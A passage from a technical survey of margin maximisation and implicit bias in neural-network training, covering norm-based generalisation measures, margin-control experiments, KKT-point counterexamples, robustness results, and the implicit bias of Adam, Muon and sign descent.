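| Product of Frobenius norms / margin | −0.30 | −0.91 | 0.58 | −0.29 |
| Path norm / margin | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Sharpness, scaled by weight size | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

The path norm combines the products of the squared weights along every path from input to output. Sharpness measures how small a change in the weights can noticeably raise the training error.

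Networks with a larger spectral measure tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, the opposite of what the bound suggests, and this held for changes in each of the seven settings. Dropout, for example, usually narrows the gap, but here it increased the norms. Deeper networks in this collection also had smaller gaps, while the products of norms grew with each added layer. The Frobenius measure ranked networks fairly well when only the learning rate changed, so much of its failure comes from comparing networks of different depths. The margin without any norm was almost uninformative. Its correlation was only 0.12 in magnitude, and its sign differs between two tables in the paper.

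Because of the stopping rule, these results provide only limited evidence about margin maximisation. An average cross-entropy of 0.01 on 50,000 images is a total loss of 500, whereas Lyu and Li's theorem applies only when the total is below $\log2$. The experiment tests whether margin measures predict the generalisation gap of ordinary networks, but not whether the late growth of the margin improves generalisation.

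In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued against judging measures by their average performance, because a measure with a good average can still be wrong every time in some situations, and a theory that explains generalisation should not be. They compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting, repeated each comparison with ten random seeds, and left out pairs whose test errors were too close to tell apart. In about 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures had at least one pair of settings for which it predicted the wrong direction of change in test error on every seed.

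A single bad pair is enough to fail this standard, so the results for individual settings are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the gap, although some based on Frobenius norms failed for small, shallow networks. Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. No measure was reliable for depth or width, but width affected the error so little that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons could be used.

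Dziugaite and colleagues also used a support vector machine to explain why a quantity in a valid bound need not be a cause of the error. One bound on the machine's error grows with the length of the learned weight vector. Scaling the vector down after training would lower the bound without changing the predictions. The length results from how the algorithm fits the data, and it predicts the error only as long as nobody changes it directly. Rescaling does not change a normalised margin, so testing whether that margin causes good predictions requires changing the margin itself.

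### Changing the margin on purpose

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, did this experiment. Their method has three parts:

1. Rescale every input to the same length.
2. Train with the squared loss $\sum_i(f(x_i)-\alpha_iy_i)^2$, which is zero when example $i$ has its target margin $\alpha_i$.
3. After every step, rescale each layer to a fixed Frobenius norm.

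If the loss reaches zero, every training example has exactly the Frobenius-normalised margin that the experimenter chose. The spectrally normalised margin can still vary, but only within limits set by the Frobenius norms.

They first used 1,000 MNIST images to reproduce the finding of Bartlett and colleagues. They trained two identical networks, one on the true labels and the other on random labels, with target margins of 1 and 10 and no constraint on the weights. The network trained on true labels had larger spectrally normalised margins and a test accuracy of 81%, compared with 8.3% for the other, about chance level for ten digits.

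Then they fixed the layers' norms and raised the target for the random labels to 100. The network with random labels now had the larger normalised margins but a test accuracy of 10%, while the network with true labels stayed at 81%.

The spectral bound still holds for both networks, but this result shows how weak it is here. The error with random labels is about 90%, so the bound for that network must be at least about 90%. The network with true labels has smaller normalised margins on the same number of images, so its bound must be at least as large, even though its error is 19%.

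Two further experiments compared "twin" networks with nearly the same Frobenius-normalised margins. In one, both networks fitted the same 500 correctly labelled images, but one also fitted 1,000 images with random labels. Their margins on the 500 shared images were too similar to tell the networks apart, yet test accuracy was 81% for the network trained only on correct labels and 35% for the other.

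The other comparison used only true labels. Farhang and colleagues drew random networks until one correctly classified five MNIST images as 0 or 1, then trained a second network to give the same outputs on those images. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of several widths. At some widths the average test accuracy of the sampled and trained networks differed significantly, even though their margins were almost identical. The training method must therefore have affected the predictions in some way that the margins did not capture. The problem was tiny, but the random search would have been impractical on a larger one.

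In ordinary training, however, the margin did affect test accuracy. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images and varied the normalised margin in three ways: by changing the size of the starting weights, by changing the target margin, and by setting the target margin and the norms together. Larger normalised margins gave better test accuracy each time. When they plotted accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the Frobenius norms, the three curves nearly coincided. This is the best evidence that the margin can influence generalisation, because the experimenters set it themselves.

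They proposed an explanation based on very wide networks. Draw the weights of an $L$-layer network at random, with a scale $\sigma$ in each layer, and keep only the networks that give every training example a margin of $\gamma$. In the limit of infinite width, the outputs of these networks on a new input follow a Gaussian distribution with

$$\text{mean}=\gamma\,C_1,\qquad\text{variance}=\sigma^{2L}\,C_2,$$

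where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the data but not on $\gamma$ or $\sigma$. The mean carries what the training data reveal about the new input, and the variance is noise. Their relative size depends on $\gamma/\sigma^L$, which plays the role of a normalised margin. With a small margin, the noise often decides the prediction.

In the model, averaging the outputs of $k$ independent networks divides the variance by $k$, which has the same effect as multiplying the normalised margin by $\sqrt k$. An average of 100 networks with small margins should therefore do as well as one network with margins ten times larger. In experiments on classifying digits as odd or even, averages of small-margin networks reached the accuracy of single large-margin networks, and the curves for real networks closely resembled those of the model.

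The model may also explain why the margin failed to predict accuracy in the other experiments. It describes a typical network among those that fit the data, but a network forced to fit 1,000 false labels is not typical, and its margins on the correctly labelled images do not show this. All of these experiments used a squared loss and small training sets, so they do not directly test the margins that cross-entropy produces during long training.

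### Fragile measures

Later work has examined how much such measures change when the network's accuracy does not. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and computed the path norm with and without division by the margin. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, both quantities fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate of 0.01, the path norm on small training sets was near 0.1, compared with 100,000 for stochastic gradient descent, and it did not consistently rise or fall as the training set grew. At a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error was nearly the same in all three versions.

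The measures also kept changing after the networks had fitted all their training examples. The path norm divided by the margin slowly fell under momentum and rose under Adam at the higher learning rate, while the test error stayed similar in size. A change in a margin measure late in training is therefore poor evidence that the classifier is getting better or worse.

Zhang and Louis suggest that a mismatch of norms may be responsible, as in a simpler problem they had solved exactly. When linear regression selects the solution with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm, for some $p$ between 1 and 2, the $\ell_r$ norm of that solution changes steadily with the size of the training set if $r<2(p-1)$ but levels off if $r>2(p-1)$. The $\ell_1$ norm, for instance, keeps changing when $p=2$ and levels off when $p=1.1$. Its behaviour depends on which solution training selects, so a measure suited to one optimiser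 can be misleading for another.

They also constructed two training schedules that produce the same classifier at every step in networks whose outputs do not depend on the overall scale of the weights. One keeps the learning rate and weight penalty fixed, and the other changes both over time. Measures that depend on the size of the weights can still differ by orders of magnitude between the two.

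Zhang and Louis also cite *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), which shows more generally that no bound can be tight in all cases when a model has many more parameters than it needs. Zhang and Louis got better results with a PAC-Bayesian bound that uses neither margins nor trained weights, and depends instead on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, this bound was close to the actual errors, ranked the data sets correctly by difficulty and tracked the fall in error with more data. However, it is the same for every optimiser and learning rate, so it cannot show whether gradient descent's preference for large margins helps it generalise.

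## 2021–2026: where margin maximisation fails in deep networks

Margin-based explanations of generalisation require training to reach a large normalised margin, but Lyu and Li's theorem guarantees only a KKT point of the hard-margin problem. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) asked when this point is an optimum and found that even a ReLU network with two hidden units can end at a KKT point that is not locally optimal.

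### A counterexample with two points

Take a two-layer ReLU network with two hidden units and no bias terms,

$$f(x)=v_1\max(0,w_1\cdot x)+v_2\max(0,w_2\cdot x),$$

and two training points, $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac14)$, both with label $+1$. Suppose that at the start the first unit is active on both points, the second is inactive on both, and $v_1$ is positive. An inactive unit has a gradient of zero, so the second unit never changes. The first unit has to serve both points, and its weight vector turns towards the vertical axis, halfway between them. Vardi and colleagues proved that, for the exponential and logistic losses alike, the training loss goes to zero and the weights converge in direction to

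$$w_1=(0,2),\quad v_1=2,\quad w_2=(0,0),\quad v_2=0.$$

Both margins are then $2\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac14=1$, and the squared norm of the weights is 8. The KKT conditions hold with a coefficient of 2 for each example.

A solution with a much smaller squared parameter norm gives each point its own unit. A unit with positive $v$ computes $\max(0,u\cdot x)$ with $u=vw$, and the smallest squared parameter norm that produces a given $u$ is $2\|u\|$. Training ends with $u_1=(0,4)$, which requires a squared parameter norm of 8. The vectors $u_1=(-0.94,0.24)$ and $u_2=(0.94,0.24)$ also give both points a margin of 1, but require a total of only 3.88. The best normalised margin is therefore 0.26, and training reaches only 0.125.

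In the trained network, moving $u_1$ from $(0,4)$ to $(-0.1,3.6)$ and $u_2$ from zero to about $(0.19,0.05)$ keeps both margins at 1 and lowers the squared norm to 7.59. Smaller moves of the same kind also lower the norm, so the KKT point is not a local optimum. Gradient flow cannot reach these improvements because the second unit is inactive.

The shortfall can be arbitrarily large. If the points are $(1,h)$ and $(-1,h)$, the single active unit needs a squared weight norm of $2/h$ to reach a margin of 1, while the two-unit solution needs $4/\sqrt{1+h^2}$. For $h=0.01$ these are about 200 and 4. But the initialisation that leads to this failure also becomes rarer as $h$ shrinks. It requires one unit to be active on both points with a positive output weight, and the other to be inactive on both. If the starting weights point in random directions, the probability of this is about 0.6% for $h=\tfrac14$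 and 0.001% for $h=0.01$. Chizat and Bach's theorem on infinitely wide networks avoids the problem by assuming that the initial units cover every direction.

### Which assumptions restore an optimum

Vardi and colleagues examined a range of architectures. In the table, "global" and "local" mean that the KKT point reached by gradient flow is guaranteed to be an optimum of that kind. "Not even local" means that, for some data set and starting point, gradient flow reaches a KKT point that is not locally optimal.

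| Network and assumption | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | Global | Not even local |
| Two layers, connections may be missing | Not even local | Not even local |
| Two layers, connections may be missing, no hidden unit has all-zero weights | Global | Not even local |
| Two layers, connections may be missing, every hidden unit has a non-zero input on every example | Global | Local, perhaps not global |
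| Two layers with shared weights, non-zero inputs | Not even local | Not even local |
| Three or more layers, connections may be missing, non-zero inputs | Not even local | Not even local |
| One layer at a time, any depth | Global | Not even local |
| One layer at a time, any depth, non-zero inputs | Global | Local, perhaps not global |

Fully connected linear networks do well because their layers end up aligned and equal in norm, which gives the smallest total weight norm for a given linear classifier. Removing connections can break this. In a two-layer diagonal network, each input coordinate has its own path, and its coefficient is the product of two weights. If such a network is trained on the single example $(1,2)$ with both layers starting at $(1,0)$, the second coordinate's two weights are zero, so each makes the other's gradient zero, and training uses only the first coordinate. Reaching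 a margin of 1 this way takes a squared norm of 2, whereas using only the second coordinate would take 1. This failure requires weights of exactly zero. If both weights of the second coordinate started at a tiny positive value, they would grow faster than those of the first and eventually overtake them.

If no training example lies exactly at the switching point of any hidden unit in a two-layer ReLU network, small changes to the weights do not change which units are on for each example. With these on-off patterns fixed, minimising the norm is a convex problem in the vectors $u_j$, so the KKT point is a local optimum. A different set of patterns may still give a larger margin.

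This argument fails with three or more layers. A three-layer diagonal network trained on the example $(1,1)$, with every weight starting at 1, keeps its two coordinates equal. When rescaled to a margin of 1, it has a squared norm of 3.78, whereas using only one coordinate would give 3. Each layer of a linear network is still optimal given the others, so lowering the norm requires changing at least two layers at once.

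Vardi and colleagues acknowledge that most of these counterexamples rely on specially chosen starting weights. The two-point ReLU example is stronger evidence because it occurs with positive probability under ordinary random starts and still holds when the data change slightly. It rules out a general theorem that gradient flow maximises the margin of ReLU networks, but it does not show how far wide networks usually fall short of the maximum. Recent work on other optimisers, such as *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), still describes the limit in terms of KKT conditions.

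### A larger margin with a closer boundary

Even if a deep network reaches the true maximum of the normalised margin, its decision boundary may not be far from the data. The normalised margin is only a lower bound on the distance from the data to the boundary, so a network with a larger normalised margin can have a closer boundary.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with $d$ training inputs in $d$ dimensions. The inputs are at right angles to each other and have length $\sqrt d$, and half of them belong to each class. Consider two networks with one hidden unit per example and the example's label as the output weight. Both give every example a margin of exactly 1. For $d=1{,}000$ they compare as follows:

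| Hidden unit for example $x_j$ | Squared norm | Normalised margin | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0,\,2x_j\cdot x/d-1)$ | 2,004 | 0.0005 | At least 15.8 |
| $\max(0,\,x_j\cdot x/d)$ | 1,001 | 0.001 | At most 1.4 |

The bias of $-1$ protects the classifier by keeping each unit off until the input comes close to that unit's own example, but it increases the norm. Without the bias, every example lies exactly at the switching point of the other 999 units. A small step towards all 500 examples of the opposite class then switches on 500 units, which together reverse the prediction.

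The example compares two networks without showing that training prefers the fragile one. For that, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved a theorem about every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network with biases in its hidden units. It makes three assumptions about the $m$ training examples:

1. Every input has length $\sqrt d$.
2. Each class makes up at least a fixed share $c$ of the examples.
3. If $p$ is the largest absolute dot product between two different inputs, then $m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$.

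A single vector then reverses the prediction for every training example when it is subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones. This vector is proportional to $\sum_i y_ix_i$ and has length of order $\sqrt{d/m}\,/c$. The result holds for any network width and starting weights, as long as the loss goes to zero. Yet a network with at least $m$ hidden units can classify the same data robustly, withstanding all changes to the inputs up to a constant multiple of $\sqrt d$.

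One vector works for all the examples because the KKT conditions make each hidden unit's weights a combination of training inputs, with positive coefficients for the class the unit supports and negative coefficients for the other. Moving along $-\sum_i y_ix_i$ therefore raises the input to every unit that supports the negative class and lowers the input to every unit that supports the positive class.

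The third assumption is restrictive because it limits the number of examples, $m$. With exactly orthogonal inputs in 1,000 dimensions, it allows at most 333 examples. For orthogonal inputs, the length of the harmful change does not grow with $d$ if $m$ is proportional to $d$. For random inputs, the assumption allows only about $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, and the length of the harmful change is of order $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. A corollary covers larger data sets if the examples with the smallest margin satisfy the assumptions, but it guarantees harmful changes only for those examples.

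Experiments suggest that the effect extends further. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir trained networks on random inputs in up to 1,000 dimensions, with as many as $d^{1.5}$ examples, until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. At least 92% of the examples had margins within 10% of the smallest margin, and moving the examples much less than $\sqrt d$ along a single direction still reversed all of their predictions. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units had almost no effect. However, the labels were random too, so the experiments give little evidence about data with real structure.

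These results are compatible with the robustness gains that Lyu and Li measured on MNIST, because a classifier can become steadily more robust during training and still end up far less robust than its architecture allows. Lyu and Li compared later stages of training with earlier ones, whereas the theorem compares the final network with the best possible one. MNIST also violates the theorem's assumptions, since it has 60,000 images with only 784 pixels each, and many of the images are very similar.

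Clustered data can produce the same problem. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes a case where the data come from $k$ clusters and gradient descent learns a two-layer ReLU network. This network withstands changes to its input only about $1/\sqrt k$ as large as a known robust network can. The type of hidden unit may matter, though. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 proof by Hancheng Min and René Vidal that gradient flow finds robust classifiers on clustered data when the units use a polynomial version of ReLU.

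### Biases, residual connections and normalisation

Most practical networks are not homogeneous, because they have biases in several layers, residual connections that add a layer's input to its output, or normalisation layers. The 2022 survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* described the implicit bias of such networks as "currently not well-understood", but partial answers already existed.

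Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*, studied sums of homogeneous networks with different degrees and separate weights. To produce a margin of $\gamma$, a part of degree $\alpha_k$ needs a squared norm of order $\gamma^{2/\alpha_k}$. For large $\gamma$, the shallowest part is thus by far the most expensive. In place of the full norm, the limiting problem minimises first the norm of the shallowest part,

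$$\min\ \|w_1\|^2\quad\text{subject to every margin being at least 1},$$

and that part drops out if the deeper ones can separate the data without it.

For example, let $f(x)=wx+abx$ and take one positive example at $x=1$. A margin of $\gamma$ requires $ab=\gamma-w$, so for a given $w\le\gamma$ the smallest possible squared norm of the weights is $w^2+2(\gamma-w)$. For any $\gamma\ge1$ this is lowest at $w=1$, so the linear part supplies 1% of a margin of 100 and 0.01% of a margin of 10,000. Nacson and colleagues point out that this reliance on the deeper part is surprising, because deeper networks are usually harder to train. Their theorem describes the weights with the lowest loss at each norm, which gradient descent may not follow. It also doesn't cover residual networks, where the parts share weights.

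Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analysed gradient flow itself and allowed shared weights. They let different weights scale at different rates. In the network

$$f(x)=a\max(0,wx+b)+c,$$

multiplying $c$ by $s$ and the other three weights by $\sqrt s$ multiplies the output by $s$. A network is quasi-homogeneous if multiplying each weight $\theta_i$ by $s^{\lambda_i}$ has this effect for some rates $\lambda_i\ge0$. Here the rate is 1 for $c$ and $\tfrac12$ for the others. The normalised margin becomes

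$$\frac{q_{\min}}{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i^2\big)^{1/(2\lambda_{\max})}},$$

where $q_{\min}$ is the smallest margin and $\lambda_{\max}$ the highest rate. A smoothed version of it never falls once the loss is low enough.

In the limit, the rescaled weights reach a KKT point of a problem that minimises only the weights with the highest rate. In the small network above, only the output bias $c$ has the highest rate. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, the last layer's weights and biases have the highest rate, because normalisation cancels the scale of the earlier layers and gives them a rate of zero.

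This lopsided norm can harm robustness. Kunin and colleagues considered a linear classifier in which some coefficients are single weights and others are products of several weights. The single weights have the highest rate, so the limit minimises only their length. The two classes are balls of radius $r$ centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with $\|\mu\|=1$. If the part of $\mu$ in the product coordinates has length 0.5, their formula gives these distances between the balls and the boundary:

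| Radius $r$ | Largest possible distance | Distance in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

As the balls shrink towards radius 0.5, the classes become easier to separate, but the boundary ends up closer to them. The product coordinates are then almost enough to separate the classes, and the limit relies on these coordinates almost entirely because their weights do not count towards the norm.

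The same norm may explain neural collapse, a pattern observed in networks trained well past zero error. The last hidden layer maps all examples of a class to nearly the same point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. Kunin and colleagues proved that every global optimum has this arrangement if the features are normalised, the norm includes only the last layer's weights, and the earlier layers are flexible enough. Training may still end at a KKT point that is not a global optimum.

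Kunin and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the rescaled weights converge and that no classifier can separate the data without the highest-rate weights. The second assumption often fails for an output bias, because a spare hidden unit with its own bias can replace it. They conjectured that in that case training discards the unnecessary weights and minimises those with the next-highest rate.

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, covered the complementary case, in which the part of the network with the highest degree separates the data by itself. A network is nearly homogeneous of degree $M$ if Euler's identity, $\theta\cdot\nabla f=Mf$, holds up to an error that grows more slowly than $\|\theta\|^M$. The normalised margin gains a correction for this error. With $\mathcal L$ as the total exponential loss, its smoothed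 form is

$$\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L)-p(\|\theta\|)}{\|\theta\|^M},$$

where $p$ is a polynomial of degree below $M$. This quantity rises under gradient flow once $\mathcal L<e^{-p(\|\theta\|)}$.

For $f(x)=a\max(0,wx+b)+c$, the degree is 2 and the error in Euler's identity is $c$, so $p(\|\theta\|)=\|\theta\|$. The total loss must therefore fall below $e^{-\|\theta\|}$, or about 0.00005 when $\|\theta\|=10$, whereas a homogeneous network only needs a total below 1. The stricter threshold ensures that every margin exceeds $\|\theta\|$ and hence $|c|$, so the classifier would still be correct without the output bias.

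Cai and colleagues proved that the direction of the weights then converges. If the network is also smooth enough, the limit is a KKT point for the simplified network $\lim_{r\to\infty}f(r\theta)/r^M$, which in the example no longer contains $c$. This agrees with what Kunin and colleagues conjectured for an unnecessary output bias. The convergence results cover ResNets without batch normalisation, but the KKT result requires smooth units in place of ReLU. The theory does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, which standard transformers use.

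### How long the limit takes

A theorem about the limit describes a real network only if training gets close enough to it, and large starting weights can delay this enormously. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, measured the delay in a diagonal linear network,

$$f(x)=\sum_i(u_i^2-v_i^2)\,x_i,$$

with every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starting at $\alpha$. The initial classifier outputs zero whatever the value of $\alpha$. Under gradient flow, the coefficient of $x_i$ is $2\alpha^2\sinh(s_i)$, where $s_i$ is proportional to the total push that coordinate $i$ has received so far.

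While the coefficients are small compared with $\alpha^2$, $\sinh(s_i)$ is close to $s_i$, so the network behaves like an ordinary linear classifier and approaches the largest Euclidean margin. Once the coefficients are much larger than $\alpha^2$, they grow exponentially in $s_i$, and the network moves towards the largest L1 margin. This change happens only once the margins reach order $\alpha^2$, which means the training loss must fall to order $e^{-\alpha^2}$. With $D$ layers, the loss must fall to order $e^{-\alpha^D}$.

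In a simulation with two layers and three training points, getting close to the L1 solution from $\alpha=1$ required a loss of about $10^{-434}$, which is too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent. From $\alpha=100$, the loss had to fall to $10^{-8{,}700}$ before the network moved noticeably away from the Euclidean solution, and to about $10^{-4{,}000{,}000}$ before it approached the L1 solution.

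Smaller starting weights and greater depth both reduce the required accuracy, but weights that start too small move away from zero very slowly during training. The proofs for the later stages also assume that the set of support vectors does not change. In simulations where it did, some paths departed from the predicted one. At ordinary losses and starting scales, Moroshko and colleagues found classifiers that matched neither the Euclidean nor the L1 solution, so neither limit describes what a practitioner would get.

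The approach can be slow even when the limit is ideal. Smorodinsky and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units,

$$f(x)=\max(0,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,w_2x+b_2),$$

on a positive point at $x=1$ and a negative point at $x=-1$, under the exponential loss. Once gradient descent classifies both points correctly, it converges to the most robust classifier, with its boundary at zero and both points at distance 1. For almost every starting point, however, the gap to that distance shrinks only like $1/\ln t$. This is the first such lower bound for a nonlinear network, according to the paper.

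The boundary lies at $(b_2-b_1)/(w_1-w_2)$. Late in training, each unit responds only to the point of its own class, so its weight and bias change by equal amounts. The numerator therefore approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the boundary returns to zero only as the denominator grows, which it does logarithmically.

With initial weights $w_1=3$ and $w_2=-0.5$ and zero biases, the boundary starts at zero. Gradient flow pushes it out to about 0.19, then brings it back to 0.08 by time $10^6$ and 0.04 by time $10^{12}$. It would not reach 0.01 until about time $10^{53}$. Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and argue that larger networks are unlikely to do better, though their proof covers only this small one. In this run, the boundary stays at least 0.81 from the nearest point, so the slow phase affects at most the last fifth of the achievable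 distance.

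## 2021–2026: Adam and other optimisers

The theorems so far describe gradient descent, but practitioners train most large networks with Adam or a variant of it. Soudry and colleagues noticed in 2017 that Adam can lead a linear classifier to a different direction than gradient descent does. Researchers later asked whether that direction also maximises some margin, and if so, which one.

### A margin for every norm

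Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Steepest descent generalises it by measuring the step in any chosen norm. If $g$ is the gradient, each step is $\eta$ times the vector $v$ that minimises

$$g\cdot v+\tfrac12\|v\|^2 .$$

With the Euclidean norm, $v=-g$. With the L1 norm, $v$ changes only the coordinate with the steepest slope, which gives coordinate descent, the method behind AdaBoost. With the largest-coordinate norm, $\|w\|_\infty=\max_i|w_i|$, $v$ changes every coordinate by the same amount and uses only the sign of each slope, which gives sign descent.

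Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that each of these methods maximises the margin relative to the norm $\|\cdot\|$ that defines it. For a linear classifier on separable data, with the exponential loss and small enough steps, the smallest margin divided by $\|w\|$ tends to its largest possible value $\gamma$.

With infinitely small steps, the proof is short. Let $u$ be a vector of norm 1 with margin at least $\gamma$ on every example, and let $\|g\|_*$ be the largest value of $g\cdot v$ over all $v$ of norm 1. Then $\|g\|_*\ge -g\cdot u\ge\gamma\mathcal L$, where $\mathcal L$ is the total loss. The weights move at speed $\|g\|_*$ and the loss falls at rate $\|g\|_*^2$, so

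$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac1{\mathcal L}=\frac{\|g\|_*^2}{\mathcal L}\ \ge\ \gamma\,\|g\|_*\ \ge\ \gamma\,\frac{d\|w\|}{dt}.$$

The smallest margin is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$. If the weights start at zero and there are $N$ examples, the normalised margin is therefore at least $\gamma-\ln N/\|w\|$, and the last term vanishes as the weights grow.

The solutions can differ even with a single training point. For the point $(2,1)$ with label $+1$, they are:

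| Norm | Method | Limiting direction | Margin in that norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Coordinate descent | $(1,0)$ | 2 |
| Euclidean (L2) | Gradient descent | $(2,1)$ | 2.24 |
| Largest coordinate | Sign descent | $(1,1)$ | 3 |

The first two classifiers label a new point at $(3,-4)$ positive, and the third labels it negative. The margins in the last column are in different units, so they can't be used to rank the classifiers.

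### Deep networks, sign descent and Muon

Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extended the result to homogeneous networks of degree $L$. The smoothed margin $\log(1/\mathcal L)/\|\theta\|^L$, with $\|\theta\|$ now in the norm of the method, never falls once the total exponential loss is below 1. Euler's identity gives $-\theta\cdot g\ge L\,\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)$, and the left side is at most $\|\theta\|\,\|g\|_*$. Together they imply

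$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1{\mathcal L}=\frac{\|g\|_*^2}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}\ \ge\ \frac{L\,\|g\|_*}{\|\theta\|}\ \ge\ L\,\frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\| ,$$

so the numerator of the smoothed margin grows at least as fast, in relative terms, as the denominator. Every limit direction is a KKT point of the margin problem for that norm. The 2025 conference version proved this only for norms whose square is smooth, which left out sign descent and coordinate descent, and a later revision removed the restriction.

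Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices. It keeps a running average of a layer's gradient, decomposes the average as $U\Sigma V^\top$ (the singular value decomposition) and steps along $-UV^\top$, so every direction with a non-zero singular value gets the same weight. Practical versions approximate $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications. The idealised version computes it exactly and is a form of steepest descent, with momentum, in the norm

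$$\max_k\|W_k\|_{\text{spectral}},$$

the largest spectral norm of any layer. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that idealised Muon leads to KKT points for this norm. The theorem assumes a smooth network, a learning rate that falls faster than $t^{1/L-1}$ and weights that converge in direction with a positive margin.

Many practitioners use Muon for the weight matrices and Adam for the remaining parameters $u$. If the two learning rates keep a fixed ratio $\eta_A/\eta_M$, the limiting norm is the larger of $\|u\|_\infty$ and $\eta_A/\eta_M$ times the spectral norm above. This ratio therefore affects which solution training favours, much as the intercept's step size did for linear classifiers.

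In an experiment from the same paper, two-layer networks learned to distinguish even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean-norm margin, Muon reached the largest spectral-norm margin, and Adam and Signum (sign descent with momentum) reached the largest ℓ∞-norm margins.

A method may generalise well for reasons other than a larger margin in the right norm. Tsilivis and colleagues generated labels with a small, sparse network and trained wider networks to reproduce them. Coordinate descent, which favours sparse weights, reached good test accuracy in more runs than the other methods. But when they trained with gradient descent until the network fitted the training set and only then switched to coordinate descent, test accuracy barely improved. They concluded that the early part of training probably mattered more than the late growth of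 the margin.

### Two answers for Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square, and updates the weights by

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\varepsilon}.$$

At each step, Adam updates the averages $m$ and $v$, giving their old values weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, typically 0.9 and 0.999. This description omits a correction for the first few steps. The stability constant $\varepsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero.

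The type of step depends on the size of the gradient relative to $\varepsilon$. If the gradient stays near $(10^{-3},10^{-5})$, then $m\approx g$ and $\sqrt v\approx|g|$, so both weights move by almost exactly $\eta$, as in sign descent. If it stays near $(10^{-10},10^{-12})$, the weights move by about $0.01\eta$ and $0.0001\eta$, in proportion to the gradient, as in gradient descent.

Gradients tend to zero on separable data, so any positive $\varepsilon$ eventually dominates the denominator of Adam's update. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks*, used this to prove that Adam without momentum leads to KKT points of the Euclidean margin problem. The same holds for RMSProp, an earlier method with a similar running average.

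AdaGrad behaves differently because it adds up all past squared gradients instead of averaging them. Each parameter's sum converges to a finite value that permanently includes the early gradients. AdaGrad's limit therefore maximises a Euclidean margin that weights each coordinate differently, and these weights depend on the starting point. Gunasekar and colleagues had already shown that the sums stay finite for linear classifiers, so the starting point and step size keep affecting the limit.

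Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, argued that training rarely reaches the stage that the Euclidean result describes. They set $\varepsilon=0$ and proved that Adam, when training a linear classifier, maximises the margin in the $\ell_\infty$ norm if $\beta_1\le\beta_2$ and the learning rates decrease to zero but have an infinite sum. If the learning rate falls like $t^{-b}$, the gap between the margin and its maximum is at most of order $t^{-b/2}$ for $b<\tfrac23$ and $t^{-(1-b)}$ for $\tfrac23<b<1$. The best exponent is close to $\tfrac13$, which is much faster than the $1/\log t$ rate of gradient descent with fixed steps, because Adam's steps do not shrink with the gradient.

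Cross-entropy and the exponential loss again lead to the same limit here, with rates of the same order in $t$, but the constants in the bounds differ. For $b$ between $\tfrac23$ and 1, the bound for the exponential loss grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, while the bound for the logistic loss grows in proportion to that number. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller.

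For linear classifiers, Adam can favour the largest-coordinate margin early in a run and the Euclidean margin later. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, estimated when each stage occurs for small but positive $\varepsilon$. When the gradients have shrunk to about $\varepsilon$, the weights have length of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and nearly maximise the largest-coordinate margin. Turning them towards the Euclidean solution requires further movement of the same order. Adam now moves like gradient descent, and the distance it covers grows only with the logarithm of the sum of the learning rates. That sum must therefore reach some power of $1/\varepsilon$.

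| Learning rate | Steps become gradient-like after | Euclidean margin gets close to its maximum after |
|---|---|---|
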